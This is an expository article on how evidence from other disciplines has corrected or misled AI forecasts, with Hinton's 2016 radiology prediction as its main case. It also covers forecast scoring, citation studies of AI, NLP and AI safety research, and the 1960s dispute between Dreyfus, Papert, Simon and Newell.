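# Cross-disciplinary evidence in AI research and the reliability of AI forecasts

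## What outside evidence is and how it should change a forecast

AI forecasters try to predict when AI systems will be able to do particular things and how this will affect jobs, economic growth or public safety. Most forecasts come from AI researchers or people who follow their work closely. But the answers often depend on questions that other fields study, such as how brains compute, how firms adopt new machinery, how novices learn laboratory work and why organisations have accidents. Plans for making AI safe depend on the same questions. Findings from those fields have corrected some AI forecasts and made others worse, so forecasters need a way to decide how much a given finding should change a forecast.

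The home field of a forecast is the field whose members make or commission it. Outside evidence is a finding produced with another field's methods, whatever the researcher's own field. For example, a computer scientist who runs a clinical trial in a hospital produces outside evidence for a forecast whose home field is machine learning. Filtering is the process by which a community notices, ignores, reinterprets or discounts such a finding.

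### One forecast, three kinds of evidence

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than humans within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

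The home field here is machine learning, which usually tests models on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with known answers. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compared chatbots with doctors on 50 difficult diagnostic cases. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for a newer model. A second version of the test, with 200 cases, deducts points for confident mistakes. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on it and the best model scored 758, although the strongest models had almost caught up with radiologists on raw accuracy.

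Medicine supplies another kind of evidence, the randomised controlled trial, in which experimenters assign people to conditions by chance so that they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the condition. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. An earlier analysis of the trial, cited in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, found that the software reduced radiologists' screen-reading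 work by 44%.

Economic statistics are another kind of outside evidence. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the decade after Hinton's talk, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

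All of this evidence bears on Hinton's forecast, and anyone who saw only one part of it would get a lopsided view. The benchmark tests whether a model can name the disease in a picture. The trial measures what happens to patients and to workload when a screening programme uses such software. The employment figures come closest to showing whether hospitals still want radiologists, but they combine the effect of AI with every other influence over the decade, including an ageing population, wider insurance cover, and the rule that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final one.

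### Where a finding gets lost

A finding can fail to reach a forecast because nobody in the home field notices it, sometimes only because another field uses different words. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) points out that computer scientists study under the name "transportability" what social scientists call "external validity". A search for one term can easily miss work filed under the other. In the radiology case, the useful number was a mundane one about how radiologists spend their time. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a study that followed staff radiologists in three hospitals in 2012, four years before Hinton spoke. They spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching.

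Forecasters notice other findings but set them aside as irrelevant. For example, the essay *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that radiology's record since 2016 is a poor guide to other occupations, because law, billing and liability protect radiologists in a way that they do not protect most workers. A check of ten AI radiology products found none that patients could legally use by themselves, and only one with a billing code, which also required human labour. Commenters objected that replacement would more realistically happen through hospitals sending their scans to an AI company, and that the law may be strict partly because the products do not yet work well enough. If the second objection is right, the legal barrier is itself some evidence of what the software can do, and the radiology record is less unusual than the essay claims.

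Mistranslation is harder to catch, because the finding does enter the forecast, but as a different claim. "Software reads scans well" turned into "hospitals will not need radiologists". Hinton later said that he had been speaking only about image analysis. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans makes the correction as an economist would, by pointing out that AI does prediction and that prediction is one component of making a decision. ecancer's report on the MASAI trial also erred in favour of AI, saying that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years afterwards. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show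 that the software did not raise this rate by more than a fifth, and it did show that.

Finally, a forecaster may understand a finding correctly but give it the wrong weight. In *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, Schum and Martin studied how people weigh legal evidence. Their subjects counted redundant testimony twice and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as corroboration, but they stopped making these errors when they judged the details of the same evidence piece by piece. A forecaster could easily double count the story of the thriving radiologist, because several magazines and broadcasters have told it, though it still covers only one profession in one country. It is just as easy to give evidence too little weight. A reader can accept that MASAI was a large and careful trial and still not change the forecast at all.

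### How to tell whether a forecast was any good

Forecast reliability is how well a forecast's probabilities and quantities match what later happens. One part of it is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for her other percentages.

The usual overall measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take the question, put in 2016, whether the United States would have fewer radiologists ten years later, and two imaginary forecasters, one who said 90% and one who said 30%. The number rose, so the outcome is 0:

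(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
(0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Nobody can score Hinton's forecast this way, because "completely obvious" is not a number. A single question also shows little, since the second forecaster may have been lucky. The score becomes informative when averaged over many questions.

The measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating a probability they did not believe. A forecaster who thinks rain is 80% likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 100% instead, she can expect 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse.

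Brier also worked through ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19 (lower is better). It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42. (Both scores are twice what the modern yes-or-no version gives, because Brier's original formula adds up the errors for rain and for no rain.) Besides being calibrated, a good forecaster has to distinguish the occasions when an event will happen from those when it won't, and outside evidence is one of the few things that might help with that in an AI forecast.

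Scores of this kind make it possible to distinguish superforecasters from domain experts, though both may be called "experts". Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments on geopolitical questions and judged the entrants by Brier score. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes superforecasters as the most accurate 2% in each tournament year. Superforecasters therefore have a measured record on general questions, while domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject and may never have had their forecasts scored.

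In the same tournaments, the forecasters who knew more about politics were more accurate, but knowledge does not guarantee skill at putting probabilities on events. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) mentions a practised group on the forecasting site Metaculus that appears to have outdone specialists in infectious-disease modelling on several questions about the pandemic. Weather forecasters seem to be both knowledgeable and well calibrated, perhaps because they find out so often whether they were right. Expertise is also limited to particular subjects. Hinton was an expert on neural networks, but the number of radiologists that hospitals would employ was at least as much a question for labour economists.

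### When discounting is rational

A forecaster can have good reason to give an outside finding less than its face value, because the finding arose in one setting and may not transfer to the one being forecast. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a "license" to carry causal effects from an experiment over to a new population, and they give procedures for deciding when the known differences between the two populations allow it. Sometimes they do not. One education experiment had different results in Mumbai and in another city, which the experimenters attributed to Mumbai pupils' better reading skills at the start. The accuracy of radiology software can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals, Mousa writes, and of the models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at a single hospital.

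A forecaster can use probability theory to work out how much to discount outside evidence. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the hypothesis that the United States will have fewer radiologists in 2036 than in 2026, and then reads about the 44% saving in MASAI. She gives probability q to Swedish screening being a fair guide to American radiology, and judges that, if it is, the result has a likelihood ratio of 4. (The 10% and the 4 are illustrations.)

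Write b for the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is false. If the finding transfers, its probability under a true hypothesis is 4b. If it does not transfer, assume that it is as likely as it would be if the hypothesis were false, so b again. Assume too that q is the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. The probability of the finding under a true hypothesis is then 4b × q + b × (1 − q), and dividing by b leaves an effective ratio of

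4q + (1 − q).

A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by the effective ratio gives the new odds, which can then be converted to the new probability.

| q | Effective ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 to 9 | about 31% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 to 9 | about 22% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The assumption about findings that do not transfer can considerably change the forecast. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) analyses a closely related problem, in which a witness is either reliable or reports at random regardless of the truth. Its model treats the rate of random positive reports as a separate quantity, and the same approach works here. Suppose a finding that transfers has an 80% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, which again gives a ratio of 4. Suppose also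 that studies that do not transfer produce such a result 80% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true, perhaps because researchers test software on clean images from one hospital. With q = 0.5, the effective ratio is then 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and the forecast rises only to about 15%.

A sensible q for MASAI is below 1 but above 0. The saving came largely from software making a second reading unnecessary, and a hospital where one radiologist already reads each image has no second reading to remove. Radiologists in the three-hospital study spent 36% of the working day reading images, so a 44% saving on every type of scan would free only about 16% of their time, while caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A reason for a higher q came from a commenter on Mousa's article, who objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing except read images. People will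 disagree about the exact value, which is one reason to ask several of them and combine their answers.

Forecasters can therefore be right to discount a finding, but they err if they set q too low or too high. If the right value is 0.5, the forecast should be 22%. A forecaster who dismisses the finding and stays at 10% should expect a Brier score about 0.014 worse, which is the square of the difference between the two forecasts. One who takes the finding at face value and says 31% should expect a score about 0.008 worse. Both penalties are small on one question, but they add up if a whole field leans the same way because of training or prestige.

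Mammography provides examples of both errors. Trials in the 1990s suggested that an earlier generation of computer-aided detection helped radiologists find more cancers. Medicare began paying for it in 2001, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. In this case, q had been too high. Anyone who then concluded that good test results for such software never carry over to real screening would have set q too low for the next generation, which raised the share of cancers caught in MASAI by almost seven percentage points.

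## What AI and AI safety papers cite and accept as evidence

If the members of a field all dismiss the same kind of finding, their forecasts will tend to be wrong in the same direction. The references in a field's papers may reveal such a habit, because a reference shows that a researcher noticed a piece of work or wanted to appear to have noticed it. Three research groups have counted the references of AI papers over long periods. Two found that AI researchers have turned away from more distant fields, and the third claims roughly the opposite.

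### References since 1950

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces AI research from 1950 onwards using the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers and the citations between them. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. In a summary of the work, Frank and colleagues also say that AI research has come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

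AI researchers and social scientists neglect each other's work. AI researchers publish far more than they used to, but social scientists' references to AI have not grown in proportion. Frank and his co-authors suspect that AI work has become harder for outsiders to follow, because AI researchers prefer specialised conferences to journals and because companies do more of the research. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank adds that social scientists are less likely to cite AI research when its authors work in industry. He worries that the social effects of a system may therefore go unnoticed until it is in use. A forecast about AI and jobs needs research from both fields, so neglect by either can make it less reliable.

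### Natural language processing

The most detailed count covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced today's large language models. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined 76,745 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. These papers contain about 3.1 million references, and other papers cite them about 1.8 million times. An automatic classifier used titles and abstracts to assign each paper that they cite, or that cites them, to one or more of 23 fields. The classifier is right about 86% of the time.

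The share of references in NLP papers that went to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, 7.6% of references went to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics, 2.6% to psychology and 1.0% to sociology. The share for linguistics was only 6.3 percentage points higher than in the average field, which seems modest for a field about language, and the share for psychology was 5 points lower. Among references outside computer science, the share for linguistics fell from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020, while the shares for mathematics and psychology grew.

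To express all this in one number, Wahle and colleagues propose a Citation Field Diversity Index:

CFDI = 1 − Σ p_f²

Here p_f is the share of references that go to field f, and the sum runs over all 23 fields. If you picked two of the references at random (allowing the same one twice), the index would be the probability that they went to different fields. It is 0 when every reference goes to one field and approaches 1 when the references are spread evenly over many. For a paper that gives 80% of its references to computer science, 10% to linguistics and 10% to mathematics, it is

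1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1 − 0.66 = 0.34.

The index depends mostly on the largest share. If the same paper divided its outside references equally among ten fields instead of two, the index would rise only to about 0.36. A low value therefore mainly means that most of the references come from one field, and it is a poor measure of how widely the authors read beyond that field.

According to the paper's abstract, the index for NLP fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. In the body of the paper, however, the index for outgoing references falls by only 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, and 0.31 is the final value for incoming citations, the ones NLP papers receive. The published shares of outgoing references still fit 0.31 better, because if 83% of references go to computer science, the index cannot be higher than about 0.31, however the rest are distributed. The exact size of the fall is therefore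 uncertain, but the index did fall, while the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08 over the same four decades.

NLP researchers also increasingly cite one another. In 1980, one in twenty references in NLP papers was to another NLP paper. The share rose to one in five in 2000 and two in five in 2020. Even so, by 2022 it had only reached the average for all fields. Some of the rise must come from NLP maturing, since a young field has little literature of its own to cite. But NLP is much narrower than medicine or psychology, so an average rate of self-citation is rather high for it. The true rate may also be higher, because only papers in the ACL Anthology were counted as NLP.

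A change among the most influential papers is harder to explain by growth. Before 2000, the most cited NLP papers tended to draw on a wider range of fields than the rest, but in the 2010s they drew on a narrower range. Students learn what a good paper looks like from the famous ones, so narrow citation may spread. Wahle and colleagues cite the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, in which most respondents thought the field should draw more on other disciplines but believed that their colleagues did not care about this. Explanations for narrower citation include the growth of the literature and Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

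### A study that finds AI opening up

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, divided into general AI, computer vision, machine learning, NLP, and web and information retrieval. They conclude that all five subfields have, to varying degrees, come to rely less on knowledge from inside the field and more on other disciplines.

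Their own measures give this conclusion only weak support. One of them is Shannon entropy, which, like the diversity index, is higher when references are spread more evenly over subjects:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of references that go to subject k. This is the closest thing in the study to what Wahle and colleagues measured, and Li and colleagues report that it has stayed largely unchanged in every subfield.

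The claim of growing openness rests more on a second measure, the number of citations from one subfield to another divided by the number expected if authors ignored subject. Computer vision, for example, supplied about 27% of the papers, so if authors cited at random, about 7.4% of all citations (27% of 27%) would run from one vision paper to another. The ratio for vision over the whole period was about 5.3, which implies that the actual share was about 39%.

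This internal ratio fell from 2.0 to 0.4 for general AI but rose from 4.1 to 6.2 for computer vision. Li and colleagues take such falls as a sign that the subfields have become open disciplines. But the ratio only compares the five subfields with one another. A general AI researcher who stops citing papers from general AI conferences and starts citing machine-learning papers lowers the ratio without having read any psychology or economics.

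The two studies also divide fields differently. Wahle and colleagues used 23 broad fields, whereas Li and colleagues used much finer subjects, so their study counts a vision paper that cites work on signal processing as citing another field. Some of the labels look odd. Li and colleagues attribute more than 40% of the outside knowledge in computer vision to engineering subjects such as computational mechanics, signal processing and aerospace engineering. The newer series also begins in 2000, when NLP's turn towards computer science was already well under way.

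The NLP data in particular has a problem. Li and colleagues list 7,280 papers from the three main NLP conferences for 2000 to 2024. A separate collection, which the next part of this section describes, has 7,643 from the same three conferences for 2020 to 2023 alone. Either many papers are missing or the table swaps two of its rows.

The findings are probably compatible. AI's subfields have been borrowing more from one another, which makes some of them look more open, while NLP as a whole has relied increasingly on computer science. But the newer study shows that generalising from NLP to all of AI is risky. For instance, around 30% of the references in machine-learning papers go to statistical subjects, while the outside sources of NLP papers are still mainly linguistics, psychology and neuroscience.

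### What safety papers use as evidence

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) suggests that AI safety researchers rarely study people, although the safety of an AI system depends partly on the people and organisations that use it. The study covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, NLP and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract to pick out candidates, and a second pass with more detailed instructions left 2,182 papers on AI safety and 4,226 on AI ethics.

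"Safety" here covers work on aligning, understanding or securing very capable AI systems, including research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. "Ethics" covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. By these definitions, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook ethics.

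The model also recorded the kinds of method and evidence that each abstract mentions. A paper can use several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
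| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Over six years, about 24 safety papers studied people, about 17 drew on systems in actual use, and about 9 audited a system. Ethics researchers don't often study people either, but they do so about ten times as often as safety researchers.

Subject matter explains only a small part of the gap. About 35% of the safety papers are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and most research of that kind doesn't need human subjects. But even if all 24 studies of people were among the other 1,421 safety papers, they would make up only 1.7% of that group.

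The choice of conferences probably matters more. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. They found only 28 papers on controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk combined, and just one was mainly about biological risk. AI companies and research institutes often publish this research in their own reports, so the low count reflects where it appears as much as the amount that exists.

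The coding has weaknesses too. Abstracts leave things out, and an ethics researcher may be more likely than a safety researcher to mention a small user study in the abstract. To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a second language model on samples of the papers, and one of the two researchers reviewed the disagreements. The models agreed well on whether an abstract mentions harm to people and whether it names Black communities. They agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The main agreement figures do not cover the method and evidence labels, which the table depends on. Moderate errors would not erase the table's large differences, but the decimals are unreliable.

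Silva and Oduro also have an openly political thesis. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, they argue that AI cannot be made safe while anti-Blackness remains unaddressed, and that the field's idea of catastrophe reflects whose lives it values. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to their definitions, which class research on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem. They therefore looked separately at the wording of the 254 papers that focus on race, and found that only three describe the harm in safety terms. They also stated beforehand which results would count against them. Their counts of methods don't depend on the thesis, so a reader who rejects it can still accept them.

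These figures fit other evidence that AI safety and AI ethics are separate communities. Silva and Oduro build on work by Roytburg and Miller, who used co-author networks to show which researchers the divide separates. Their definition of safety is broader, since it includes robustness and explainability. In Silva and Oduro's data, only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, and fewer than one in ten used the vocabulary of ethics. By contrast, about two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the machine-learning and NLP conferences. A safety researcher who attends only those conferences would still come across plenty of ethics research, but would miss the work presented at the ethics conferences.

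### How researchers rate studies of people

Counts of published papers don't show whether a missing study is one that researchers never wanted to do, couldn't afford or had rejected by reviewers. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers directly, surveying 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewing 17 of them. Of the 93, 32 described their work as mainly technical, 26 as sociotechnical (concerned with how people and AI systems affect one another), 25 as governance and 10 as normative, which includes philosophy.

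Every group said it would value doing more research with human subjects. To see whether the groups differed, Bo and colleagues described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be for studying each. Some methods involved people, such as testing a remedy with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark.

For a serious harm that is already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that study people 0.74 points higher than the others. Technical researchers also preferred these methods, but by 0.32 points less. The preference was 0.33 points weaker for future harms. Together, these estimates imply that a technical researcher would rate the two kinds of method about equally for a serious future risk such as human extinction, with a difference of 0.09 points.

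This result is milder than "technical researchers reject human studies", and it's partly reasonable, because nobody can run a trial of human extinction. But researchers can already study behaviour that could help cause or prevent such a disaster, such as whether an AI company's staff ignore a warning.

Interviewees gave some good reasons for caution about human studies. One governance researcher said existing trials of how people interact with AI are badly designed and poorly controlled. Another interviewee pointed out that companies update their models too often for anyone to test every version on people. Several complained about the construct validity of both human studies and benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what they are said to measure. An industry researcher objected that people invent a scale from 0 to 100, treat it as a measure of goodness and then all work towards it.

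Other reasons had more to do with training and status. Technical researchers were less familiar with qualitative methods such as interviews, and one suspected that qualitative evidence is easier to manipulate. Among human studies, several interviewees preferred uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with access to an AI system. These trials produce a number, which suits people who are used to optimising numbers. One theoretical researcher avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would think she was there only because she was a woman doing "woman" research. A doctoral student described disguising a thesis on social questions as ordinary AI research to satisfy a supervisor.

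Respondents rated lack of time, money and participants as the biggest barriers. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), these averaged 2.6, 2.3 and 1.8, with no significant differences between technical and sociotechnical researchers. One researcher abandoned a study of how people and AI interact, which would have cost about $300,000, after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Uncertainty about methods held technical researchers back more than sociotechnical ones (1.9 versus 0.9). Technical researchers were also more inclined to use existing data and found ethics approval more of an obstacle.

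Much of the shortage that Silva and Oduro counted could therefore exist even if every safety researcher thought highly of human studies, and a funder could reduce it without changing anyone's opinion of those studies.

The sample limits what one can conclude. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so people with no interest in the other side were less likely to take part. Few industry researchers took part, and the interviewees had volunteered to discuss human research. Bo and colleagues, who all have experience of such research, argue that the real gap between technical and sociotechnical researchers is probably larger than the one they measured, because the strongest sceptics stayed away. That's plausible, but it also means that the sampling casts the most doubt on their most encouraging finding, the general agreement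 that human studies are valuable.

### When the missing evidence mattered

Studies of people have challenged an assumption behind explainable AI, a field that builds tools to show why a model gave a particular answer, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced it. Bo and colleagues describe how the field developed these tools assuming that people would work better with a model if they could see its reasons. Studies by Bansal and colleagues in 2021 and Kaur and colleagues in 2024 then found that explanations can increase over-reliance on the model and lead to worse decisions.

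A plausible explanation may persuade someone to accept a wrong answer that she would otherwise have questioned. Researchers could discover this only by testing explanations on people, because checking that an explanation describes the model accurately does not measure how it affects the reader.

Any safety plan in which a human reviews a model's decisions and the reasons given for them relies on a similar assumption. It is less clear how far the finding applies to safety research. Much interpretability work is meant for specialists, who may be harder to mislead than ordinary users, although Kaur and colleagues studied people who work with machine learning. The studies show that a safety plan cannot simply assume that explanations help, though they do not show that explanations always do harm.

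Citation counts could not have revealed any of this. They show that a field seldom cites psychology, but not whether an uncited finding from psychology would have changed a conclusion. Psychology probably has nothing to add to a paper on how to train models faster. Findings can also reach researchers without appearing in their references, through a textbook, a colleague or, as Wahle and colleagues suggest, an earlier paper in the field that cited the outside work. And an author can cite a finding for appearances and ignore it.

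Most forecasts appear outside conference papers. Silva and Oduro classified only 6 of the 2,182 safety papers as mainly about strategy and forecasting. Hinton made his prediction about radiologists on stage, without references.

How much a missing finding matters to a forecast depends on how strongly it bears on the question. One relevant paper may be enough to change a forecast, even if a thousand irrelevant ones would not. A bibliometric survey would count the study of how radiologists spend their working day as one missing reference, but that study bore directly on whether hospitals would still need radiologists.

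## Philosophy and psychology in the early AI disputes, 1958 to 1986

In old disputes, enough time has passed to check whether the outsiders a field ignored were right. In the 1960s, leading AI researchers dismissed two outsiders who were each partly right: Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who thought the researchers' forecasts were far too optimistic, and Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist who wanted to build learning machines modelled on networks of nerve cells.

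### Four forecasts for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist and one of the founders of AI, gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, his collaborator on some of the earliest AI programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about programs.

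They had some grounds for confidence. Their Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs using heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next), proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. But they admitted in the same speech that computers had so far dealt mainly with well-structured problems (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

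The chess forecast failed. According to AGIRecord, a website that scores old AI forecasts, the best programs of 1968 were well below master strength. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. No program had proved an important new theorem by 1967 either. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, but a person had posed the problem, and Simon and Newell had predicted that a program would both discover and prove a theorem. Many psychologists started to describe the mind as a processor of information, though most of their theories were not programs. The music forecast is hard to score because the result depends on which critics one asks.

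Some people who knew other subjects were sceptical from the start. In Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, someone recalls laughing at the chess forecast because he "knew too much about chess". Memories of having been right are weak evidence, but Dreyfus wrote down his doubts before the forecast's deadline.

### Dreyfus's case against AI

RAND, a research organisation in California, hired Dreyfus as a consultant to assess Newell and Simon's work. Brey (2001) says that the contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND.

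Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by examining AI's record. He thought the field had a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, the only improvement Dreyfus could find was that programs could play on a full-sized board, though they played badly. The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. In the same year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, published a prediction that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and Anthony Oettinger, who built the first mechanical dictionary, now called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality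 translation "grim".

Much of this evidence came from AI researchers themselves. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already explained the optimism in a survey of machine translation. Researchers thought they were nearly finished because they had quickly solved many problems, but those were the easy ones. Anyone who distrusted Dreyfus could have checked this pattern without relying on him.

Dreyfus explained the pattern with ideas from psychology and phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving a problem and compared the transcripts with their program's steps. Dreyfus interpreted the transcripts differently. One chess player began by noticing that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers far fewer than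 100 positions before a move, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that this player had found the rook by checking the pieces one by one. He concluded that people first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then start "counting out" moves. He called this awareness fringe consciousness, after a phrase of the psychologist William James.

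He described two more abilities that he thought computers lacked. People can distinguish what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, an idea he took from the psychologist Max Wertheimer. They can also tolerate ambiguity, as when a chess player makes the idea of "danger" only as precise as the next move requires.

Dreyfus argued that a digital computer needs every relevant fact spelled out. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but may also consider that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would have to either check every such fact, and never finish, or leave some out and occasionally miss the one that mattered.

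On this basis Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas. Computers could handle the first two, rote association and simple formal tasks, including, in his view, checkers. They could make only a little progress on the third, complex formal tasks such as chess and go, and none on the fourth, which covered everyday language, riddles and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns. He argued that significant progress in the last two areas would require "computers of an entirely different sort", and that current difficulties suggested that "the boundary is near". In the meantime he recommended that people and computers work together. In chess, for instance, the player could pick the promising area and the machine could calculate the moves.

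### Papert's rebuttal

AI researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's paper. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic, and he delayed the paper before deciding that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to withhold it. Brey reports that Newell and Simon criticised it vigorously.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught, wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He called Dreyfus irresponsible and incompetent and diagnosed him with "amateur scientist syndrome". The diagnosis is an example of what sociologists call boundary-work. Dreyfus had himself compared AI researchers to alchemists and accused Simon of giving a misleading impression of progress in chess.

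Papert also had good arguments. He pointed out that introspection is a poor guide to how a machine must work, or even to how a brain works. A person looking at a clear blue sky, for example, does not notice that the retina consists of separate cells. In the horse race example, Dreyfus was asking the computer for superhuman intelligence, since people fail to consider relevant facts too. When one method failed, Dreyfus tended to conclude that no method could succeed. He never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Later forecasters tried to answer that question with estimates of the brain's computing power.

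Some of Dreyfus's technical claims were simply wrong. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of "as many as twenty moves", and used this to explain why computers could play checkers but not chess. Papert did the arithmetic. Even with only five legal moves per turn (he thought seven more realistic), the number of sequences would be

5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion.

A checkers program that examined every sequence of moves, at one microsecond each, would need about three years to choose a single move. Successful checkers programs therefore did not search them all, and checkers differed from chess only in degree.

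Dreyfus's evidence was also out of date, since he took most of it from an anthology published in 1963. Papert arranged for him to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost heavily. An AI newsletter reprinted the game with a sentence from his paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the present, not making a prediction. This was a fair reading of the sentence, but his theory gave no reason to expect a much better program so soon.

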